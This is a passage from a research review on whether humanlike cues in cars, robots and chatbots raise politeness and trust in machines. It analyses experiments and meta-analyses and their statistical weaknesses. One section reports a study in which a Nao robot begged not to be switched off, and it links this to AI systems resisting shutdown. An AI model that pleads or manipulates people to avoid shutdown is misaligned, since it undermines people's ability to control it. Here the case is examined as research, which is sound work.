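None of the later studies found an effect close to the original. A few comparisons favour politeness, but the teams made many, and some would probably come out positive by chance. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger ran the largest tests, adding cues such as pictures and voices to automated surveys in three studies, each with more than 1,000 people. They expected respondents to present themselves more favourably when the survey was more humanlike. They found only one significant effect, and it was very small. A survey is less engaging than a conversation, but these studies had enough participants to detect effects that the laboratory experiments would miss.

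### A driverless car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered nearly the same script. Only the comparison between the two self-driving cars tests the effect of humanlike cues.

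Participants filled in a questionnaire after a six-minute drive. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. Waytz and colleagues expected people who trusted their car to stay calmer, so they measured the change in heart rate and had 42 students rate how startled each driver looked on video.

Drivers of Iris thought the car had more of a mind (*d* = 0.65), were calmer in the crash (*d* = 0.68) and blamed the car less for it (*d* = 0.44). But answers to the eight questionnaire items on trust, such as how safe drivers felt and whether they would rely on the car in heavy traffic, did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars (*p* = .14). When Waytz and colleagues averaged these items with the two crash measures, overall trust was higher for Iris (*d* = 0.48).

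The published effect sizes are probably a little low because they seem to be calculated as if all 100 people were in the two groups being compared. With about 33 people in each group, the reported test statistic for overall trust implies a *d* of about 0.57, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. The true effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

Waytz wrote in Slate (2014) that the more humanlike features a car has, the more people trust it to operate competently. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since staying calm in a crash may reflect trust, a soothing voice or the feeling of having company. The two crash measures correlated at only 0.28, so they may not have measured the same reaction.

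The evidence that perceived humanness explains the effect is even weaker. Waytz and colleagues supported this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They treated the ordinary car, the plain self-driving car and Iris as three steps on one scale, which combines the effect of self-driving with that of the name and voice. Their measure of humanness also asked how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route. Someone who considers a car competent will rate it highly on these questions and on trust, whether or not it seems human to them.

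Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that the team did the research through a grant with General Motors, which wanted to know whether people would trust such cars. No independent replication appears to exist, and one would be valuable, though the grant doesn't make the result wrong.

### Trust after errors

Humanlike cues might also affect how people respond when a system becomes less reliable. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually got worse. Participants lost trust less readily in the more humanlike advisers, especially under greater uncertainty. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in humanlike ways, these differences largely disappeared.

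This is one of the most relevant early findings for the argument that humanlike systems lead people to follow wrong answers, because a person whose trust falls slowly as the advice gets worse will follow more bad advice. But the human adviser differs from the computer in its label as well as its cues, so comparing the avatar with the computer is more informative.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes an attempt to replicate the finding with a vocabulary task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. Each participant received advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and then 0%. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

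The task and some of the advisers were new, so this was not a close replication. An adviser that is wrong every time may also fail so obviously that its appearance no longer matters. Still, the result fits the video studies in *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis, which suggest that people base their trust in an artificial agent more on its performance than on humanlike looks or behaviour.

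### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people planned a week and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A hidden experimenter chose its replies from a script. With some participants the robot told jokes and talked about its birthday, and with others it only did the task. At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot then objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared.

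Thirteen of 43 people left the robot on when it objected to being switched off, compared with 1 of 42 when it said nothing. The difference is 28 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 to 42, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size is uncertain. People who switched the robot off took an average of 10 seconds when it objected, compared with 4.7 seconds when it said nothing.

The jokes and personal stories had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on. The longest delays, averaging 14.4 seconds, came when a robot that had been purely functional objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. Because the delays varied so widely between people, the average may depend heavily on a few slow participants.

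The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to an emotional request than that a humanlike manner makes them compliant. Some who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious what it would do next, feared doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a free choice. Participants also lost nothing by leaving it on. Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot* quoted a news summary saying that people "will refuse" to turn off a robot that begs for its life, but 30 of the 43 people who heard the plea turned it off.

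There appears to be no close replication of this study either. In a similar experiment in 2007, Christoph Bartneck had people switch off a talking, catlike robot that pleaded with them. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, a scientist insisted, and every participant eventually complied. The two results are compatible if a plea can sway people who have no reason to switch the robot off but not people who are told to. The situation where people are told to is more important for an AI system that resists shutdown.

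### Why the politeness effect disappeared

The simplest explanation is that the original result was a false positive or greatly exaggerated a small effect. The samples were tiny, and most later tests found little or nothing. Experiments on machines can also rely on weak findings from research on people. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to test whether a watching robot changes how well people perform a task. They first tried to show that a watching human does. Neither a study with 45 people nor a second attempt with a harder task found a difference, so they never ran the robot version. But their samples were also too small to rule out modest effects.

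If the politeness effect was a false positive, people should rate a chatbot about the same whether they give the rating to the chatbot or on a separate page. Other effects of humanlike cues might still be real, but the politeness experiment would not be evidence for them.

Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people have grown used to computers. The Stanford students used computers daily, but mostly for word processing and email, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was a novelty. In this explanation, social responses appear when a technology is new and fade as it becomes ordinary. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, adopts this explanation and argues that people will respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are still emerging. It predicts that new users will show the strongest effects, and that results from the first years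 of chatbots will overstate later effects.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Heyselaar points to successful studies that used new technology and failed ones that used familiar technology, but classified the technologies after the results were known. Heyselaar also counts robots as familiar by 2021, although most people had never used one. In the Munich study, only 5 of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, yet the students showed no reliable politeness effect. Other studies show that people's enthusiasm for a robot tutor or a chatbot friend fades within weeks, but someone can lose enthusiasm for a machine and still be polite to it. The explanation would also fit the original results but contradict the theory behind them, since Reeves and Nass held that experience with a technology makes no difference.

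*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revised version of the theory, in which experienced users develop separate social habits for machines. For example, they might thank a chatbot but see no need to spare its feelings when reviewing it. Effects would then depend on the habit rather than simply shrink with time.

The effect may also need a more social machine than a desktop computer. In that case, chatbots that say "I" and hold a conversation should produce it even in experienced users, and removing those features should weaken it. The failure with Pepper counts against this, because a robot that gestures and tells stories is much more humanlike than a 1990s computer. But participants in that study didn't rate Pepper as significantly more humanlike than the tablet, and the conversation lasted only about 90 seconds.

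Recent results with language models are more favourable. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, tested with 48 people whether users prefer a computer with a personality like their own. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested the same idea in three experiments with 100 people each. They instructed language models to write as if anxious or calm, or extroverted or introverted, and in the last experiment, which was preregistered, to mirror or reverse the participant's own personality. People felt closer to models that shared their traits, even though they knew they were talking to an AI. According to UX Magazine, the effects were moderate and the main measure was a six-item scale made for the study. Mirroring someone's personality also changes what the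 model says, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a cue such as the word "I".

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 chatbot study, with more mixed results. A conversational, humanlike writing style again increased people's feeling of dealing with someone, which in turn improved their attitudes to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in the original, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

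People may treat even a very social machine differently from a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. If social responses were as automatic as originally theorized, these beliefs should matter much less.

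A direct test would have new and experienced users rate either a plain or a humanlike chatbot. Half would give their rating to the chatbot itself, and half would enter it in a separate survey that they know is not shared with the chatbot. If the politeness effect fades with habituation, it should appear mainly in new users. If it requires a more social machine, it should appear mainly with the humanlike chatbot. If the original finding was a false positive, no group should show an effect. To detect a *d* of 0.2 for each combination of user and chatbot type, the experiment would need about 400 people in each of its eight groups, or around 3,200 in total.

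## What pooled studies of robots and chatbots show about trust

Most early experiments were too small to measure an effect precisely. A meta-analysis can give a more precise estimate by combining many of them, but any bias the studies share remains in that estimate.

Researchers on robots and chatbots usually use a random-effects model. This assumes that the true effect varies between studies because the machines, tasks and participants differ, and it estimates the average of those true effects. Each study's result counts in proportion to its weight:

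weight = 1 / (*v* + τ²)

Here *v* is the study's sampling variance, which shrinks as the sample grows, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. A study with 100 people might have a *v* of about 0.04, and one with 1,000 people a *v* of about 0.004. If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ² is zero and the larger study counts ten times as much. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, τ² is 0.16. The small study then has a weight of 5.0 and the large one 6.1, so the small study counts almost as much.

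High heterogeneity therefore gives more influence to small studies, whose estimates are the most likely to be inflated. It also makes the average a poor guide to any particular system. With an average *d* of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, about 95% of the true effects would lie between −0.3 and 1.3. Some humanlike cues would then reduce trust, even if the confidence interval for the average were well above zero.

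### Two estimates for robots and other agents

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 people. Humanlike design had an average effect of *d* = 0.50 across all outcomes. The average effect on trust was 0.73, but it could be small or very large (interval 0.22 to 1.24). The effect on behaviour was 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59), and the effect on task performance was unclear. When researchers changed only the context, for example by describing the robot in human terms, the effect was close to zero, so a name or a life story alone may have little effect.

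Roesler and colleagues left out studies of the uncanny valley, the proposed dip in people's reactions when a robot looks almost but not quite human. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 people, describes earlier findings on this dip as inconclusive. But if the dip exists, excluding these studies removes cases in which a more humanlike robot does worse, so the average will be too favourable to humanlike design in general.

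Their correction for publication bias also raised the estimate, although correcting for missing null results should lower it. A higher estimate would imply that large positive effects went unreported, which is unlikely. Such corrections are based on lopsided patterns in the results, which large real differences between studies can produce without any bias. The correction is therefore not a good reason to believe in a larger effect, and it doesn't rule out missing null results.

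Xu and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect when they pooled research on social cues in robots, chatbots, virtual characters and voice assistants. Across 44 effects on trust from 4,147 people, they got a correlation between 0.14 and 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.28 to 0.35. They give a range because the original studies reported nine of the 44 results only as "not significant", without a number. Counting these as zero gives the lower figure, and dropping them gives the higher one.

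| Type of cue | Effects | People | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 912 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Voice | 8 | 1,456 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Language | 7 | 510 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Face and gaze | 6 | 473 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Movement | 8 | 567 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

Voice and appearance had the smallest effects on trust, although Lombard and Xu had ranked a human voice and shape among the primary cues. Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the uncanny valley, people's belief that machines are objective, and synthetic voices that now sound nearly human.

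Some of the comparisons also don't fit their categories well. One of the seven language comparisons is between a robot that made errors and one that did not, which is a difference in performance. Without it, the language correlation falls from 0.22 to about 0.20. Two of the appearance comparisons measure how trust varies with a character's body size. Three others, from de Visser and colleagues, compare a human adviser with an automated one, so they combine the effect of the label with the effect of cues. Without these five, the appearance correlation falls from 0.10 to about 0.08, or a *d* of roughly 0.15.

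Effects varied moderately between studies (*I*² of 42 to 47%). The lower estimate implies that most of the true effects lie between a *d* of about −0.1 and 0.7. The effect of cues on trust was larger when the robot was physically present and smaller in university samples. These patterns are suggestive at best, because seven characteristics were tested on only a few dozen effects.

To check for publication bias, Xu and colleagues calculated a fail-safe number, which is how many unpublished null studies it would take to make the average lose its statistical significance. A high number is some evidence that the effect isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether the average is inflated. It is more useful to know that the average hardly changed when they ignored sample size (0.135, compared with 0.138 when larger studies counted for more). If small studies had exaggerated the effect much more than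 large ones, the average that ignored sample size should have been clearly higher. However, the average sample was 94 people, so this mostly compares small studies with other small studies. The largest study in their list, with 640 people, found a correlation of only 0.07.

### Why the estimates differ

The gap between 0.73 and roughly 0.3 is partly due to imprecision. The interval from Roesler and colleagues contains the whole range from Xu and colleagues. If the two sets of studies were independent, the difference between 0.73 and 0.28 would have an interval from about −0.1 to 1.0, so chance alone could explain it. A precision-weighted average of the two estimates would be close to 0.3. Quoting 0.73 as the effect of humanlike design on trust without its interval would be a mistake.

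The gap may also come partly from which studies each team pooled. Roesler and colleagues covered only robots, and humanlike cues may affect trust more when they come with a body in the same room. The finding on physical presence supports this explanation, but Roesler and colleagues found no significant difference between real robots and pictures or videos of them. They also excluded uncanny valley studies, which could have widened the gap because Xu and colleagues did not list such an exclusion.

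A larger meta-analysis, *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021), pooled 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI. According to *Talking body*, a study of how people perceive artificial agents with different bodies and voices, the meta-analysis found a positive link between anthropomorphism and trust. But Blut and colleagues define anthropomorphism as how humanlike customers *perceive* a robot to be, not how humanlike a company has made it. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether adding a humanlike cue, such as a face, changes trust. They also found stronger support for perceived humanness affecting customers' intention to use a robot through its perceived usefulness and intelligence than through relational factors such as rapport.

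This is consistent with earlier meta-analyses, cited by Xu and colleagues, in which a robot's performance contributed more to people's trust than any other factor. A humanlike cue is likely to affect trust most when users can see little of how well the system works.

### Attitudes and behaviour

Xu and colleagues excluded five articles for measuring trust by behaviour, such as how people allocated resources, so their estimate covers only self-reported trust. Roesler and colleagues included behaviour and found an effect on it (0.32) that was less than half the effect on trust (0.73). But behaviour is a broader category than behavioural trust, and the intervals around the two effects overlap so much that the difference isn't statistically reliable.

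The same gap appears more clearly in research on health chatbots. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments with 4,525 people. "Communication competence" means skill in managing a relationship through conversation. The chatbots most often showed it through empathetic responses, such as acknowledging that the user's situation was hard. Others made small talk, told jokes, used emoji or described experiences of their own. Qin and colleagues excluded robots and animated characters, so the results concern what the chatbot says and not how it looks.

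Chatbots with more of these skills got better evaluations, with an effect of 0.45 (0.24 to 0.66) in Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* that corrects for a slight bias in small samples. The effect on use was 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26), which is not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is 0.34, and its interval would be roughly 0.1 to 0.6 if they were independent. Users' psychological outcomes, such as mood or stress, improved by 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78). The effect on health outcomes was 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.50), but this estimate is based on three studies, and removing one changes it to between 0.00 and 0.44, depending on which is removed.

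Both main figures combine different outcomes. The 0.45 for evaluations covers trust along with liking, satisfaction, perceived warmth and similar ratings, so it is not an estimate for trust alone. The 0.11 for use covers people's stated intention to use the chatbot as well as what they did. If a pleasant chat affects intentions as it affects other ratings, the effect on actual behaviour could be even smaller than 0.11.

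Many of the chatbots also gave more information. Some explained which symptoms had led to a diagnosis, and others summarised what the user had told them earlier. People who rated these chatbots as more competent may have been right, so the 0.45 is better read as the effect of a more skilful conversation than of emotive wording.

Qin and colleagues rated only one of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as raising some concerns and 11 as having a high risk. They found no sign that small studies reported larger effects, but their test had little power because it used just one randomly chosen result from each study. The effect on evaluations did not change significantly with publication year, while the effect on use fell by 0.04 a year.

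Even if behaviour is harder to measure than attitudes, random noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Noise multiplies a standardised difference by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of only 0.5, a true effect of 0.45 would appear as about 0.32, still almost three times the effect on use.

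It is more plausible that ratings are easy to change, because they have no consequences for participants, who may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. This matters a great deal for risk arguments, because the harm usually comes from what people do rather than how they rate a system.

Klein (2025), who pooled experiments on text chatbots in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, found that humanlike cues improved attitudes of trust, as did Roesler and colleagues. But Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) point out in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* that both analyses included many studies in which participants judged an agent without interacting with it. The results may therefore reflect first impressions instead of the trust that develops in use. In the health studies, people who only watched or read a conversation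 gave about the same evaluations as people who had one. However, only three studies used recorded conversations, and the interval for the difference, −0.67 to 0.52, is too wide to show that the two groups respond alike.

None of these teams estimates the effect separately for preregistered studies, which would be the most informative comparison after what happened in priming research. Zhou and colleagues come closest, having scored each study they included on the rigour of its design, including whether it was preregistered. They found that the scores did not systematically affect the results.

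### Human and artificial partners

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 162 studies that compared a machine with a person, rather than more humanlike machines with less humanlike ones. In each study, participants dealt one-to-one with a partner they believed to be either human or artificial, and the human and artificial partners performed equally well. In one experiment, people gave a short speech and got feedback from a robot or a human. The human used the robot's script, practised its pacing and was matched to it in height.

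The table gives the average difference for several responses. Negative numbers mean that the artificial partner scored lower.

| Response | Difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived capacity to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
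| Self-reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People saw human partners as more likeable, more competent and far more capable of intentional action than machines, but they trusted both about equally. They also disclosed about as much about themselves to machines as to humans (a difference of 0.03, interval −0.16 to 0.21). They were much less generous and helpful towards machines (a difference of 0.65), so they did notice and care whether their partner was a machine.

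The evidence that people trust machines about as much as humans is fairly strong for behavioural trust. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no average difference by about 13 to 1. For self-reported trust the ratio was less than 3 to 1, which Zhou and colleagues class as ambiguous, so people may report slightly more trust in humans.

Earlier comparisons of this kind had mixed results. In 2015 Fox and colleagues found that virtual characters controlled by people had more social influence than characters controlled by computers. In 2023 Huang and Wang found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Zhou and colleagues object that both studies pooled very different responses, from perceptions to task performance. Their own results for generosity and trust were quite different, which justifies the objection.

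### A ceiling for humanlike cues

These results suggest a limit on how much humanlike cues can raise trust. The cues can at most make a machine seem like a person, so if people trust a human only 0.11 standard deviations more than an equally capable machine, the cues should not raise trust by much more than that. Using the far ends of the intervals, the limit would be about 0.23 for self-reported trust and 0.16 for behavioural trust.

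The estimate of 0.28 to 0.35 from Xu and colleagues is above this ceiling, and the 0.73 from Roesler and colleagues is far above it. One possible reason is that the effects reported in cue studies are inflated. In replications across the social sciences, effects shrank by 60%. The same reduction would turn 0.28 to 0.35 into about 0.11 to 0.14, well below the ceiling. That reduction is probably too large here, because it comes from replications of positive findings, while Xu and colleagues included null results.

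The other possibility is that artificial partners came close to humans in trust because many of them already had humanlike cues. Many were robots or virtual humans with faces, voices and scripts written for people. If these cues had already raised trust, the comparison with humans reveals little about how much more people trust a humanlike machine than a plain one. But in that case, agents without a body should have trailed humans by more than robots and virtual humans did, and Zhou and colleagues found that the gap was about the same whether or not the agent had a visible body. They had 18 studies of behavioural trust and 25 of self-reported trust, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

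The inference also assumes that becoming more human always adds trust. A person's warmth may raise trust, while the possibility that they will cheat, gossip or get bored may lower it, and these influences could cancel out. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), who pooled research on customers' responses to automated and human agents, describe automated agents as hybrids that seem partly humanlike and partly like a machine. People could in principle trust a chatbot with a kind manner and a machine's reputation for impartiality more than either a person or a plain program. Trust would then exceed the ceiling, but it would not depend on seeming human as such.

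Studies that match the partners' performance are also limited because they do not directly test the usual worry that a friendly manner makes people overrate a system that performs badly. Participants rated the human as more competent even though both partners performed alike, but this did not lead to noticeably more trust. A cue that only makes a chatbot seem cleverer might have equally little effect on whether people rely on it, at least when they can watch it work.

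An average near zero can also result from opposite effects in different situations. The *I*² was 61% for behavioural trust and 77% for self-reported trust, so people probably do trust humans more in some settings and machines more in others. An upper limit calculated from the average can't rule out a large effect of cues on lonely users, for example, or in a medical emergency.

Finally, the studies tested an earlier generation of machines. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no experiment with generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the agents followed fixed rules or had a hidden human operator, and most participants interacted with them only once. The ceiling therefore gives reason to doubt large average effects in short encounters, where the partner's performance is visible, but it is much weaker evidence about long-term use, such as confiding in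 a chatbot every evening for a year.

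## Text chatbots: names, avatars, emotive wording and trust

The pooled estimates come mostly from robots and scripted agents. Humanlike cues such as a name or a friendly tone have less to add to chatbots built on language models, because even the plain versions write fluent, polite sentences. These chatbots are also easier to study because researchers can put a live one inside an online survey, so some recent experiments have hundreds of people per group.

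### What users notice

In their first experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot seem human. The 1,100 participants talked for at least four minutes to GPT-4o, whose instructions barred it from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. On similar scales, 90% rated it as intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

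Their answers to open questions were very different. Participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, the speed of the replies, how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and whether it seemed authentic (18.4%). Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy, and almost nobody mentioned consciousness. Many people will apparently tick "conscious" when a questionnaire offers the word, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. This matters because researchers nearly always use such scales to measure perceived humanness, the middle link between cues and trust.

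The percentages are rough. A language model sorted the answers into 38 categories. When two researchers sorted a sample by hand, their agreement averaged only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between conversational flow (32%) and consciousness (under 0.5%).

Perceived humanness also varied by country, averaging 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This difference (*d* of about 0.57) was larger than the overall effect of any design change in the second experiment. Some of it may exist because people in some countries choose the ends of a survey scale more often.

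### Money sent to a more humanlike chatbot

The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, independently varied a chatbot's humanlike presentation (such as a name and a casual tone) and its sociable conversation (such as warmth and follow-up questions). About 600 people talked to each of the four resulting chatbots. The table shows how much more humanlike participants rated the other three chatbots than the plainest one, on a five-point scale.

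| Version | Increase in humanlike rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike presentation only | 0.204 | 0.070 to 0.339 |
| Sociable conversation only | 0.181 | 0.045 to 0.317 |
| Both | 0.386 | 0.251 to 0.522 |

The separate effects of the two sets of cues add up almost exactly to their combined effect, so neither set seems to depend on the other. The test statistic for the full set implies a *d* of about 0.32. The cues also raised most of the other ratings, but not perceived intelligence, competence or consciousness.

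In the trust game, participants sent practically the same amount to the most and the least humanlike chatbot (*t* = 0.038, *p* = 0.97). With *n* people in each of two groups, *d* is about *t* × √(2/*n*), and the published degrees of freedom imply about 598 people per group:

*d* ≈ 0.038 × √(2/598) ≈ 0.002

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(2/598), or about 0.11. Assuming equal groups, the 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.11 to 0.12.

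This interval excludes a conventionally small effect of 0.2, but not an effect of 0.1. It also excludes the 0.28 to 0.35 that Xu and colleagues found for self-reported trust in older research, although they measured trust differently. If we assume that the amounts sent had a standard deviation of 30 points, the upper limit would be 3.6 points, or 9 cents of a $2.50 stake. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

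The game used real money, which makes its result more convincing than one from a questionnaire, but it measures only one kind of trust. Participants had to guess how much the AI would return, and the instructions described it as motivated to maximise its own points. Someone could consider a chatbot a reliable source on nutrition and still expect it to keep the money. The conversations were also short and about everyday subjects, and every version ran on GPT-4o, which limited the contrast between them.

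Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because perceived competence did. On this view, people rely on a system when they think it is capable and acts in their interest, and a name or a friendly manner changes neither belief.

### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasise that the effects of humanlike design depended on culture. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust, willingness to use the AI again and the feeling that the AI would make a good friend. In Japan, the version of the AI with humanlike presentation but no added sociability lowered all three.

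They call these analyses exploratory, which is fair given the sample sizes. Each country had 400 participants, or about 100 per version, so a difference between two versions is significant only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.28. A true effect of 0.1 would reach significance only if the observed effect were nearly three times that size.

Nine measures of trust and engagement, three humanlike versions and six countries also make 162 possible tests, about eight of which would be significant by chance even if no cue had any effect. A significant result in Brazil and a non-significant one in Germany would not show that Brazilians and Germans differ, because the gap between two countries has a wider margin of error than the effect within either. That gap would itself need to be about 0.39.

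The Japanese result is also hard to interpret because the full set of cues did not significantly raise perceived humanness there. It is therefore unclear whether seeming human contributed to the lower trust. Culture may still matter a great deal. A study comparing only two versions, with 400 people per version in each country, could detect effects of 0.2 in Brazil and Japan separately.

### A name, a photo and a tone of voice in financial advice

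The ten-country study combined the name with an emoji, a tone and a reply speed, so it cannot show which of them mattered. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) varied three cues separately. In the study, 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was called either "David" or "bot#156", and its picture was either a photo of a person or an image of a computer. Its style was either friendly, with small talk and visible pauses for "thinking", or distant and procedural. A window beside the chat suggested what to type, which kept the conversations similar.

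Style had the largest effect on perceived humanness (*d* = 0.18). The photo had a smaller, borderline effect (0.13). The name "David" had no measurable effect on its own (0.005), although many discussions of humanlike design mention names first. People who saw all three humanlike cues rated the adviser as more human than people who saw none (0.35).

Reani and colleagues measured self-reported cognitive trust (in the adviser's competence and reliability) and affective trust (in its warmth and goodwill). The cues had no significant effect on either. About 628 people saw each version of each cue, so an average difference between the two versions would be significant if the observed *d* were above roughly 0.11.

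Nevertheless, Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism increases both kinds of trust and makes the recommended investment seem less risky. They base this on a mediation analysis, which researchers often use to argue that perceived humanness explains the effect of a cue.

### What mediation analysis can and cannot show

A mediation analysis of a humanlike cue has two paths. Path *a* is the effect of the cue on perceived humanness. Path *b* is the relationship between perceived humanness and trust among people who saw the same version. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, and the direct effect, *c′*, is whatever remains:

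total effect = *a* × *b* + *c′*

Path *a* is a causal effect because experimenters randomly assign people to talk to David or the bot. But experimenters cannot assign perceived humanness, so path *b* is a correlation. People who like technology may rate the adviser highly on both. The influence could also run the other way, if convincing answers make an adviser seem more human.

This can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, half the users are enthusiasts and half are sceptics, and the humanlike version raises everyone's humanness rating by 0.4 points without changing anyone's trust.

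| | Humanness, plain version | Humanness, humanlike version | Trust, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Sceptics | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The cue has no effect on trust, so the total effect is zero. Among people who saw the same version, each extra point of humanness goes with one extra point of trust, so path *b* is 1 and the indirect effect is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The direct effect must then be −0.4, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that seeming human raises trust while something else about the cue lowers it by the same amount.

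Another problem with the financial study is that its main model starts from perceived humanness instead of the cues, so neither of its steps, from humanness to trust and from trust to perceived risk, involves random assignment. In a simple correlation, participants who found the adviser more human also thought the investment slightly riskier (*r* = 0.10). Humanness was linked to lower perceived risk only through cognitive trust. Affective trust was linked to slightly higher perceived risk in one model and had no reliable relationship with it in another.

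However, the lack of a significant total effect doesn't prove the indirect effect is zero. Suppose each standard deviation of perceived humanness raises trust by 0.3. The cues in the ten-country study raised perceived humanness by 0.32, so trust should have risen by 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.1, which lies inside the interval of −0.11 to 0.12. With 600 people per group, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. An 80% chance would have required nearly 1,600 per group.

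The same numbers also limit the plausible slope of the second path. If the cues affect trust only by making the chatbot seem human, that slope is the total effect divided by path *a*. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.32, the estimate for path *a*, gives roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so the trust game is compatible with a slope of 0.3 and with a slope of zero. The correlational slopes in the financial study, in the same units, are about 0.4 for cognitive trust and 0.6 for affective trust. A slope of 0.6 would predict an effect of nearly 0.2 in the trust game, which is outside the interval. Either part of that correlation is not causal, or people's feelings about an adviser's warmth are only weakly related to how much money they would send it.

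### Kai and InfoBot

For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in Germany, one on reading about a chatbot and one on using it. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that answers patients' questions, which stressed either the risks or the benefits of such systems. Some readers also got a paragraph describing the chatbot as humanlike, others got one describing it as machine-like, and the rest got neither.

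Among people who read about the risks, the machine-like paragraph raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.74). The humanlike paragraph raised it by 0.28 (0.03 to 0.54), which was no longer significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. Among people who read about the benefits, the gain from the machine-like paragraph disappeared. Averaged over both articles, the machine-like paragraph raised trust by about 0.24 points (*d* of roughly 0.18).

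This result is better evidence that favourable claims raise trust than that people trust machines for being machines, because the machine-like paragraph also praises the system. In the materials that Silva Luna and colleagues published, that paragraph describes the AI's answers as free of personal prejudice and fatigue, credits the AI with mechanical precision and contrasts it with stressed doctors who overlook details. Readers who had just seen a warning about invented facts and poor data protection had good reason to find this praise reassuring. Participants then answered trust questions about whether such systems are reliable. The humanlike paragraph has the same flaw, since it mentions that the chatbot's manner can create trust.

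In the second experiment, 868 people used a chatbot to learn about brain-computer interfaces. One version, "Kai", had a human avatar, wrote in the first person, used phrases such as "good question" and asked a short question in every reply. The other, "InfoBot", had a chip icon, avoided the word "I" and wrote formal, neutral German. Both worked from the same background text.

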